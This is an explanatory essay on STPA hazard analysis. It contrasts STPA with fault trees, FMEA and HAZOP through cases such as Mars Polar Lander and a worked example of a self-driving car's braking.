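# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA): its critique of component-by-component hazard analysis and its use for AI systems

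## Hazard analysis and the basic terms

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis, the family of techniques engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with students and colleagues for complex systems that depend on software, such as aircraft. Researchers have since tried it on AI. Engineers using older techniques mostly look for parts that could fail, while an STPA analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe and the circumstances that would make them so. These commands may come from a person, a program or an organisation.

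A hazard analysis should give designers a list of the ways their system could do harm, the likely causes, and requirements that would prevent them. Ideally, a team starts the analysis when the system is only a concept, repeats it as the design becomes more detailed, and returns to it when someone changes the system in service. Starting early mainly saves money, because a flaw costs much less to fix on a drawing than in a finished aircraft. Some techniques can't be used that early because they need a parts list or a nearly settled design.

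Industries use the basic terms differently, so they need to be defined. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *loss* as the loss of anything stakeholders value and cannot accept losing, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission, a reputation or private information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material, and the loss is the deaths that might follow. The plant's engineers can control whether material escapes, but they cannot control the wind and may not be able to choose how close the plant is to a town. Under these definitions, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, even though it can lead to a loss, because nobody building an aircraft wants to prevent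 it from flying.

### Three older techniques

The first two techniques share a worked example, the brakes of a hypothetical airliner described in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015). A "green" hydraulic circuit with its own pump normally supplies the brakes. If it loses pressure, a valve switches to a "blue" circuit with a second pump. If that pump fails too, an accumulator (a store of pressurised fluid) holds enough to stop the aircraft.

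**Fault tree analysis (FTA)** works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of events that could produce it. H. A. Watson devised it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. For example, the event "no hydraulic pressure reaches the brakes" sits above an AND gate with three inputs: the green circuit loses pressure, the blue pump fails, and the accumulator fails. The first input sits above an OR gate, since the green circuit loses pressure if its pump fails or its shutoff valve closes. If the inputs are independent, the analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate and, for small values, roughly adds them at an OR gate. If each of the three inputs occurs once in a thousand flights (an invented figure), the top event has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion flights. A shared cause, such as one maintenance mistake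 on both circuits, would make that calculation invalid. Analysts use fault trees to find which combinations of failures lead to an event that someone has already identified, and how likely those combinations are.

**Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** runs the other way. The analyst goes through the parts one at a time, lists how each can fail, and follows the consequences upwards. Recast as a row of an FMEA, the loss of the green pump looks like this:

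| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the brake system | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydraulic pump | Supplies no pressure | Selector valve switches to the blue circuit | Pilots can still brake, by direct mechanical command, with the wheels working in pairs instead of singly |

FMEA is good at finding a single part whose failure would be serious on its own. Aviation engineers use the two techniques together, entering the failure rates they collect in an FMEA at the bottom of the fault tree.

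A hazard and operability study (**HAZOP**) looks for ways a plant could depart from its designers' intent, including ones that only make it hard to run. The method began in the chemical industry in 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries met three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant. The company then refined their method into a standard review. A team divides the plant into sections and, for each one, pairs guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") with physical quantities (flow, pressure, temperature). For a cooling-water line, "less" and "flow" give "less flow". The team then asks what could cause that (a half-closed valve, say), what would follow (the reactor overheats), and whether the existing alarm would be enough. A medium-sized plant takes around forty such meetings, and the result depends heavily on who is on the team.

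Engineers use all three techniques mainly to find departures from a design's intended behavior. The results therefore depend heavily on how they write down that behavior.

### How a safety requirement reaches the parts

Civil aviation's way of doing this is unusually well documented. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two companion guides: ARP4754, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. Neither is law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists both as related guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its circular on one acceptable way to satisfy the agency's rule for aircraft systems.

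Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, then ask what would happen if each were lost or went wrong, and grade the result by severity. A catastrophic condition, meaning one with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". A hazardous condition, one grade lower, must be "extremely remote". Bozzano and colleagues put "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and "extremely remote" between that and 10⁻⁷. In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. To guard against a shared maintenance mistake, the FAA counts a group of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

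The next step divides the hypothetical airliner's work into nine basic functions, including control on the ground. That includes slowing the aircraft down, which the wheel brakes do in part. The brake system must therefore meet numbered safety requirements derived from these functions. One of them, S18-WBS-R-0321, requires the loss of all wheel braking during a landing or an abandoned take-off to be "extremely remote". The first design had one brake computer and one hydraulic circuit backed by an accumulator. A preliminary safety assessment of that design led to two more requirements, for at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure and for a two-channel computer with several modes of braking. The division continues until each requirement applies to a part that somebody can build and test.

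The last step works because a system meets its requirement if every part meets its own and the parts' requirements together imply the system's. Engineers usually establish this by review, analysis and testing. Bozzano and colleagues, a team from Boeing and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, automated the work. They wrote the requirements as formal contracts, then used software to check that the contracts fitted together and that a model of each component met its contract. They also found that one design flaw affected more of the candidate designs than SAE's worked example had reported, which suggests that people doing this by hand can easily miss cases. A proof that a design meets its requirements covers only the requirements that someone has written down.

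*Traceability* is a record of these links that can be followed in both directions. An engineer who wants to save weight by removing the second hydraulic pump can look up the requirement that calls for it and the safety assessment that produced that requirement. An inspector can start from "loss of all wheel braking" and find the design features and tests that address it.

Many of the requirements at the top of this chain are probabilities. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson cites one that limits inadvertent braking of all wheels late in the take-off run, after the speed at which the crew can no longer safely stop, to fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁹ occurrences per flight. The SAE airliner has almost the same requirement in words ("extremely improbable"). The figures agree, because the airliner can fly for about five hours, which at 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson objects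 that engineers who write requirements this way are specifying safety as if it were reliability.

Civil aviation, though, does more than add up failure rates. The FAA separates failures, after which a part no longer works as intended, from errors, such as a mistake in a requirement. In 1998 one of its advisory groups raised the concern that techniques suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones with a lot of software. Regulators and manufacturers have since relied on *development assurance*, a set of planned checks that should give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected such errors. ARP4754 is the main guide to it. Its latest revision puts more emphasis on finding unintended behaviour and adds a method for tracing cascading effects, according to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, a vendor's summary. The dispute with Leveson is over whether methods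 that begin by dividing a system into parts can catch hazards that arise from interactions between the parts.

### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Reliability is therefore relative to a specification, which can be wrong.

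The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is Leveson's example of reliable parts that were unsafe. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground, and it relied on sensors in the landing legs to detect this. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that kind of leg. The software engineers had instructions to treat the signal as a landing, so their program cut the engines about 40 metres up, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. An FAA engineer would presumably call this an error in the requirements and agree that nothing had failed.

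Conversely, an unreliable part can be safe. A railway signal that breaks down every week but always turns red when it does will delay trains without causing collisions. Engineers call this fail-safe design. Leveson gives a human example: an operator who ignores the written procedure is, strictly, unreliable, but operators have sometimes prevented accidents this way because the procedure was wrong for the situation.

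Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. The two properties also differ at the level of a whole system, since a chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

This rests on the idea of an *emergent property*, one that depends on how parts interact and that nobody can determine by examining each part alone. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, gives the example of a valve. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench. But asking whether the valve is *safe* makes no sense without knowing what plant it sits in and what the rest of the plant does when it opens, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another.

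### STAMP and STPA

Leveson came to the subject by chance in her first week on a computer science faculty, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about "software safety" on a torpedo project. By about 2000, by her account, she had grown discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed the assumptions behind those analyses. Her 2004 paper introduced a replacement, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which built on post-war systems theory and the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. STAMP is a model of why accidents happen, and STPA is the procedure that she and her students built on it for analysing a design. STPA has a full chapter in *Engineering a Safer World* (copyright 2011, usually cited as 2012). The 2018 handbook, which she wrote with her former student John Thomas,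 gives step-by-step instructions.

The central change is from preventing failures to enforcing constraints, which are conditions the system's behaviour must meet for the system to stay safe. Leveson illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. An investigator looking for failures finds the rubber O-ring that did not seal the joint, while one using STAMP asks why nothing enforced the constraint that hot gas must not escape. That question leads to the O-ring, but also to the choice of joint design, the O-ring erosion that engineers had seen after earlier flights, their worries about cold weather, and the managers who approved the launch anyway. STPA applies the same thinking before an accident, in four steps that run from the losses people want to avoid to the scenarios that could cause them. Leveson and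 Thomas maintain that an STPA can include whatever the older techniques would have found, because a failed component is one of the ways control can break down.

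## The argument that studying parts separately misses hazards

If an STPA can take in whatever the older techniques find, the case for switching depends on whether those techniques miss anything. Leveson thinks they do, and that doing them more carefully won't help. The argument, which Leveson and Thomas give in the opening chapter of the handbook, comes down to four steps:

1. The older methods divide a system into parts, or its behaviour into chains of events, then study the pieces separately and combine the results.
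2. The combined result is right only if dividing the system does not distort the property under study.
3. In systems that depend on software, and on people supervising that software, dividing the system does distort safety.
4. So the older methods will miss hazards in these systems, especially hazards that arise when parts that all work as specified interact.

Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by weighing its parts separately and adding up the figures, because a wheel weighs the same on the bench as it does under the wing. They can usually work out reliability from the parts too, with more arithmetic. Leveson and Thomas accept that analysing parts separately was adequate for the safety of older electromechanical systems, but think it stopped being adequate once software let engineers build systems whose behaviour nobody could fully anticipate.

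### Four assumptions

Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing a system by dividing it into parts works if four assumptions hold: each part operates independently, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results. They don't match an accident to each assumption, but cases from the handbook and from Leveson's later work show how software and human operators can violate all four.

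The assumption that components are independent can fail in avionics software. An airliner may run functions from several manufacturers on shared computers, and engineers manage the connections with an interface document that lists each signal's format and timing, but not the logic that produces it. They then assume that a change to one function can't affect another as long as the document stays the same. Leveson and Thomas take a counterexample from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the FAA, involving a yes-or-no signal called "flaps extended". A "yes" could mean that the flaps have left the retracted position, that they have reached the first extended position, or that the pilot has moved the flap lever. The flaps leave the retracted position almost at once but may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach the next, and if the hydraulics fail, the lever can move while the flaps don't. If the flap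 team decides late in development to compute the signal from the lever, the interface document doesn't change, so nobody tells the designers of the functions that use the signal.

Bartley and Lingberg propose adding a review of each change that crosses functional boundaries to existing practice, with the engineers who receive the signal judging the change's effect. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can explain and solve the problem, but they do not work through the example.

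The second assumption failed in a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Pilots kept breaking the simulator's rudder pedals, which were the same as those in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's programmers had left that movement out. Without it, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. An engineer testing only the pedals would have recommended stronger ones, and an engineer studying only the pilots might have recommended more training. The cheaper and better fix was to correct the software.

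*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, in which feedback loops were central. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop, warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that this liquid could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and produced gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they added heat, which produced more gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the vessels burst. The safety devices had all worked as designed until then.

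One of the handbook's cases shows how the fourth assumption, about pairs, can fail. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The weapon software had a feature, apparently unknown to anyone involved, that substituted a better-placed missile if the selected one had a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Without the test, the substitution feature or the antenna, the live missile presumably would not have been fired. An engineer who checked how the pilot interacted with the software, and then how the software interacted with the antenna, could have found both interactions acceptable.

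These cases damage the assumptions, but it is less clear that they damage the older methods as much. The assumptions describe what must be true for engineers to combine separate results simply, and engineers don't always combine them that way. The FAA already treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Bozzano and colleagues' contract checks cover how components fit together, at least where someone has written the interaction down. Leveson's description fits FMEA best, while a fault tree starts from an unwanted event in the whole system rather than from a single part.

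### The requirement nobody wrote

The argument implies that traceability cannot show that a system's requirements cover every hazard. An inspector can follow every link from a top-level requirement down to a component and its tests, and find every link sound, even though the requirement that would have prevented the hazard was never written.

The handbook gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them off, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferry had both worked as intended. An audit of the device's paperwork would probably have found nothing wrong, because it did not include a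 requirement that the car still start after a ferry crossing.

Leveson considers that software usually contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended when that behavior is unsafe in the system around it. Software does not wear out or stop at random. She attributes most software-related losses to errors in requirements, where the developers made a wrong or incomplete assumption about what the software should do or did not provide for some state of the system or its surroundings. Operators now spend more of their time supervising automation, and they often do the wrong thing because they misunderstand what state the system is in, not because they slip at random.

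Civil aviation's development assurance is meant to catch errors such as missing requirements. However, a reviewer checking a car alarm's requirements for gaps still needs some reason to consider a car parked on a ferry.

### Mars Polar Lander

The case that Leveson and others cite most for this argument is more complicated than it first appears. The fullest account is JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, by a review board that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) appointed after the spacecraft disappeared in December 1999. Each of the three legs had its own sensor, and the software had 50 milliseconds after touchdown to cut the engines before the lander might tip over. The board reconstructs the early shutdown as follows:

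1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs spring open. The jolt makes a sensor read "touchdown" for somewhere between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If it gets two "touchdown" readings in a row, it stores a flag recording that this leg has landed.
3. About a minute later, the radar registers an altitude of 40 metres and the software permits engine shutdown. It first checks for sensors stuck on "touchdown". The false signal has long since ended, so the sensor passes as healthy.
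4. The flag is still set, the sensor is healthy and shutdown is now permitted. The software cuts the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the surface at about 20. Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line of code that clears the flag.

Nobody can confirm this sequence because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the evidence comes from tests. A false signal always sets the flag if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more, and never does if it lasts less than 10. Engineers opened the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg produced a signal of 25 milliseconds or more. The board thought the engines had probably shut down early, provided the lander was still working properly when its final descent began.

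In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. JPL's board found instead that a written system requirement called for early reading, because sudden processor loads had caused trouble on other missions. The next sentence of that requirement prohibited any *use* of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40, to protect against failed sensors and false signals. Engineers left that sentence out when they copied the system requirements into the software specification, so the software met its specification but violated the system requirement.

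On that reading, the loss looks like a clerical failure in a sound process. The system document contained the right requirement, and one person could have found the gap by checking that document against the software specification sentence by sentence, which is the check that traceability makes possible. A new theory of accidents seems unnecessary to explain the loss.

However, the omitted sentence might not have been enough, because it did not mention false signals from the legs. The programmers did prevent the engines from shutting down above 40 metres, but they did not discard what the software had stored before then. A programmer who read "do not use the data" could easily have thought the existing code complied. The board concluded that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements adequately covered protection from false signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar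 Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's database of lessons learned, also notes that no specification or test plan called for a check that the software was immune to false signals. That requirement was missing, so tracing would not have found it.

Some people knew enough to write it, but they did not write the software. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians opened the legs with the flight software running, which might have exposed the problem, but an error in a drawing had led them to wire the sensors wrongly. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not open the legs again. Engineers discovered the flaw only after the loss, when someone testing the 2001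 lander pressed the "touchdown" button too early and let go, and the engines unexpectedly cut out later in the run.

*Specification errors?*, a slide from a University of Washington software course, describes the case as "unclear". The lecturer notes that each section of the software worked as specified, but one relied on a stored value that the leg bounce had changed. The lecturer adds that the fault might lie in the specification between sections, in the code or in the testing. That assessment seems fair. The loss is good evidence that parts can meet their specifications and still destroy a spacecraft, but weaker evidence that dividing up the work made this unavoidable.

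### Could a fault tree or a HAZOP have found it?

After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than fifty senior specialists to work through everything that could go wrong during the upcoming descent of its sister craft, Mars Polar Lander. Their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing to the specialists, who then had no concerns.

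A fault tree can therefore contain an interaction hazard. The lander's fault tree included this one, but nobody traced that branch into the code. After the loss, a fault tree led reviewers to a second flaw in the spacecraft's software. The software was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the timer could start only once a command had arrived, so if the main receiver was broken, the software would never switch to the backup. JPL's board suggested that future teams consider drawing a fault tree before planning their tests, to identify which paths through the logic to try.

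Leveson and Thomas write that decompositional analysis "cannot identify" flawed software requirements and flawed system designs, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They are nearly right about FMEA, because each row of an FMEA table starts with a part failing, so a part that works as specified gets no row.

Fault trees can represent hazardous interactions between parts, but the method does not always prompt analysts to look for them. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner made a soft landing in Moscow in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip, so the software kept the thrust reversers shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers would open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. An analyst could draw this sequence beneath "aircraft fails to stop on the runway",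 with an AND gate joining the shut reversers to the high engine power. But fault tree analysis has no step that requires analysts to consider what pilots will do if they are mistaken about the reversers. An analyst who expects pilots to add power only when the reversers are open will leave the branch out.

HAZOP gives a team better prompts. Leveson calls it very powerful and grants that its users look for deviations as well as failures. At Moerdijk no safety device failed, but the flow of gas to the flare did stop. A team applying the guide word "no" to the flow in that line could well have asked what would stop it and traced the cause to the protection system. The team would have had more trouble identifying the chemical hazard. An earlier version of the catalyst had passed tests with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, although similar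 incidents had occurred at other Shell plants. The team could not have learned this from the guide words. An STPA analyst would have had the same difficulty, unless something led them to question an assumption that everyone at the plant shared.

### Repairing the older methods

If the problem is a lack of prompts, engineers could add some. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University in Germany, made a related proposal on a system-safety mailing list in July 2014, in response to an MIT paper that had used STPA to redo the aircraft-brake example from ARP4761. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) writes that FMEA, fault trees and a related technique, as the aerospace industry commonly uses them, all miss things that engineers need to find. One of his examples is an Airbus A330 that pitched without a command from its pilots near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, injuring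 people on board. A faulty unit had been sending spikes of bad data, which the flight control software processed as valid. He considers it obvious that the usual techniques could never have found this problem.

He disagrees with Leveson about the remedy. He argues that engineers could do much better with small improvements, without having to learn "an entire sociological-system model". In his view, the defect is that engineers who finish an FMEA or a fault tree have no reliable way to tell whether it is adequate. He recommends devising a valid check and adding it to the existing methods.

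Ladkin's one worked example is a pressure vessel that many textbooks use to teach fault trees. In 2000 his group did a simple causal analysis of the vessel's control loops, then converted the result into a tree by formal rules. He says this tree was plainly more complete than both the one in the standard US handbook and Leveson's 1995 version. This supports his point that engineers can repair a fault tree. It also partly supports Leveson, because the repair began with control loops, which is roughly where an STPA begins. Ladkin also reports the standard complaint about such demonstrations, that any doctoral student can improve a technique until it works better on a chosen example.

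Twelve years later, Leveson answers that no attempt to extend the traditional techniques to cover software has succeeded in practice. She gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess. The pressure vessel is a textbook example, so it isn't evidence from practice either. At the end of the paper she allows that the process industry must upgrade its methods even if STAMP is not the answer, and Ladkin agrees that an upgrade is needed.

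An added check is also limited, because engineers can only check a fault tree against some description of the system. If the description of a lander does not mention that its sensors misread when the legs open, the tree can pass the check and still be missing the branch for that error.

### Is STPA complete?

The same limit applies to STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that including software and operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". This is a strong claim, and some parts of the method support it better than others.

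The firmest part of STPA is its list of ways in which a control action can be unsafe. A command can be missing when it is needed, wrong for the situation, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time, and it is hard to think of another possibility. But the list covers only the commands that analysts have put on their diagram, and they still have to think of the situations in which each command would be dangerous. They also have to identify losses and hazards before they can trace a command to them.

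Finding the causes is more open-ended. In an appendix to the handbook, Leveson and Thomas replace Leveson's earlier diagram for this step because it was too abstract and did not distinguish between human and automated controllers. They describe the new one as "more complete" but say there are too many potential causes to fit on it, so it serves as a set of prompts and can still leave causes out.

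Mars Polar Lander illustrates how STPA's prompts might help. An STPA analyst would have written down "engines cut before touchdown" almost immediately, but so did the people who drew the fault tree. STPA would have differed in the next step, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to find out why the controller could have a false picture of the process, not just to record that it could. For the lander, that means asking what could make the software register a landing that had not happened. This would have led the analyst to the sensors and, with luck, to the engineer who had seen the test results, although nothing in STPA guarantees that anyone would have asked that engineer.

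STPA also divides the system. Its analysts draw separate controllers and processes, and examine commands individually. The handbook describes systems as "atomistic", meaning that people can separate them into interacting components. Leveson therefore objects only to decomposition that loses the interactions between parts. A control diagram keeps many of these interactions because it shows commands and feedback as lines between the boxes. Interactions that nobody thinks of as control, such as an antenna standing in front of a missile, are easier to leave out.

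Outside MIT, the Norwegian assurance company DNV makes a similar argument in its undated essay *Reductionism vs Systems approach*. The essay says no single model can reveal every kind of cause, so it recommends several models of each system, covering its parts, surroundings, structure and mechanisms. DNV's claim is more modest than the handbook's, and more believable, because it accepts that even the full set of models does not guarantee finding every hazard, which depends on how rigorously people do the work.

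There is also some direct evidence that STPA can miss problems. Ladkin recalls that in 2010 Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, analysed an example from Leveson's then-recent book with Alloy, a tool for checking logical models of software, and found problems that the STPA had missed. Jan Sanders, in Ladkin's group, then began analysing the same example with another method and found more problems, which Jackson seemed to have missed too. Ladkin still counts STPA among the better methods available. He is most doubtful about analysing human behaviour. Experienced crews flew a Turkish Airlines jet into the ground at Amsterdam in 2009 and an Asiana jet into a sea wall at San Francisco in 2013 after they stopped monitoring the basics on final approach, which every pilot learns to do in the first lesson. Nobody could explain why they stopped, and Ladkin thought there was about zero chance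 that any method would simply produce the answer.

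## How STPA works, step by step

STPA has four steps. Analysts define losses, hazards and constraints; draw the control structure; look for unsafe control actions (UCAs); and write loss scenarios that explain how each UCA could occur. They repeat the steps as the design gains detail.

In an invented example, a car drives itself at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its perception software turns camera and radar signals into *tracks*. Each track records one object's position and class ("vehicle", "bicycle" and so on), and a track's age is the time since it was opened. When the software changes an object's class, it closes the track and opens a new one. A separate brake controller acts only on tracks at least 0.6 seconds old, because false detections usually vanish sooner and braking hard for nothing is dangerous. Once the controller starts braking, it continues until the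 car stops.

A stationary obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which here is 225/12, or 18.75 metres. It can therefore travel another 21.25 metres, which takes 1.42 seconds, before it must brake. A 0.6-second wait seems to leave enough time.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Stakeholders choose the losses. Leveson and Thomas advise them not to mention components or causes yet. Two losses are enough for the car:

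- **L-1:** Death or injury.
- **L-2:** Damage to the car or to things outside it.

Next come the hazards. Each one names the system, describes a condition to prevent, and ends with a link to the losses it could cause:

- **H-1:** The car has less road than it needs to stop before an obstacle [L-1, L-2].
- **H-2:** The car brakes hard with nothing in its way [L-1, L-2].

Neither hazard always leads to a loss. If the obstacle is a deer, it may jump clear, and if the road behind is empty, needless braking harms nobody. Leveson and Thomas suggest limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also ban the word "unsafe", since a hazard like "the car is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what makes the car unsafe.

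Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it:

- **SC-1:** The car must have enough road to stop before any obstacle [H-1].
- **SC-2:** The car must not brake hard with nothing in its way [H-2].

No car can always satisfy SC-1, because a child can run out five metres ahead. The method therefore allows constraints that apply after a hazard has occurred:

- **SC-3:** If the car has too little road to stop, it must detect this and reduce the harm [H-1].

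None of these constraints specifies a radar, a waiting time or any other solution. Choosing a solution this early could lead engineers to overlook a better one.

### The control structure

The control structure shows who or what commands what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. An analyst can begin with a single controller, one command and one controlled process, which is nearly all the invented car needs:

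```
  BRAKE CONTROLLER
  Process model: is something in the way, and how far off?
  Algorithm: brake for a track in the car's path once it is 0.6 s old
     |                          ^
     | brake command            | tracks (position, class, age)
     v                          |
  BRAKES                     PERCEPTION
     |                          ^
     | braking force            | camera and radar signals
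     v                          |
  THE CAR AND THE ROAD AHEAD
```

The *process model* is what the controller takes to be true, and the *control algorithm* is its rule for choosing commands. Human controllers also have both, usually called a "mental model" and "procedures".

Analysts can derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas's main example is an airliner's automatic brakes. One of the brake computer's responsibilities is to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding. The invented car's controller is responsible for braking for real obstacles, so it needs feedback on whether an obstacle is real, which the age of the track provides. An arrow labelled just "obstacles" would leave out the track's age, which is one reason to avoid vague labels.

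Drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. Uber had this problem with its self-driving test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The cars were Volvos with their own automatic emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the brake module could not prioritise between commands from Volvo's system and Uber's, and the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo's system therefore switched off whenever Uber's was driving.

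That resolved the conflict but removed a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The diagram shows functions rather than physical layout. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire might spread between them.

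### Unsafe control actions

For each command on the diagram, the analyst asks when it would lead to a hazard if the controller withheld it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for the wrong length of time. The last question applies only to commands that continue, such as holding the brakes on. If a command has a strength or direction, the analyst also asks whether it could be too weak, too strong or the wrong way. The brake command produces at least six UCAs:

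| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The brake controller does not give the brake command when the car is closing on an obstacle in its path | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The brake controller gives the brake command when nothing is in the car's path | H-2 |
| Given, but too weak | UCA-3: The brake controller commands too little braking to stop before an obstacle in the car's path | H-1 |
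| Too late | UCA-4: The brake controller gives the brake command more than 1.42 s after an obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead, with the car at 15 m/s | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-5: The brake controller stops giving the brake command while the car is still moving towards an obstacle | H-1 |
| Applied too long | UCA-6: The brake controller keeps giving the brake command after the car's path has cleared | H-2 |

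UCA-6 already raises doubts about a design choice, since this controller always brakes to a standstill, even if the deer has gone.

Every UCA has five parts. In UCA-4 they are:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brake controller | gives too late | the brake command | more than 1.42 s after an obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead, with the car at 15 m/s | H-1 |

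The context matters most, because an engineer would never build in a command that was unsafe in every situation. Some beginners write the result instead ("brakes late, causing a collision"), which leaves out when the command is unsafe. Others write the controller's incorrect model of the situation ("brakes late when it treats the obstacle as new"). That is one possible cause of late braking, and including it in the UCA would exclude the others.

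Analysts invert UCAs just as they invert hazards. UCA-4 becomes a constraint on one controller:

- **C-4:** The brake controller must give the brake command within 1.42 s of an obstacle coming into view 40 m ahead, with the car at 15 m/s [UCA-4].

For other speeds and distances, the limit is *d*/*v* − *v*/2*a*, where *d* is the distance at which the obstacle comes into view. Early in a project, nobody may know these numbers, so Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) in their place.

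They also tell analysts to keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. In Tempe, for example, Uber relied mainly on the human operator to respond in an emergency, but the NTSB found that she had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

#### Finding the contexts systematically

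Analysts can miss a context if they rely on imagination alone. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, proposes building contexts from the variables in the hazard descriptions. His example is a train door controller. The train is moving or stopped, there is an emergency or not, and the train is aligned with a platform or not. That makes eight combinations, which he reduces to five table rows by ignoring a variable where it makes no difference. For each row, the analyst decides whether opening the doors would be hazardous, and whether opening them too early or too late would be. A second table covers not opening them. A computer can generate the combinations, but engineers still have to judge which ones are hazardous.

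Thomas also shows how to check the results for contradictions. Let R(S, CA, C) mean that the requirements oblige controller S to give command CA in context C. Let HP mean that giving the command there causes hazard H, and HNP that not giving it does. Safe requirements must satisfy two rules:

- HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C)
- HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, even for different hazards, no requirement can satisfy both rules. A fire on a moving train could be such a case, since passengers could fall out if the doors open and would be trapped if they stay closed. Thomas suggests looking beyond the door controller for a solution, such as letting passengers walk through to the next carriage.

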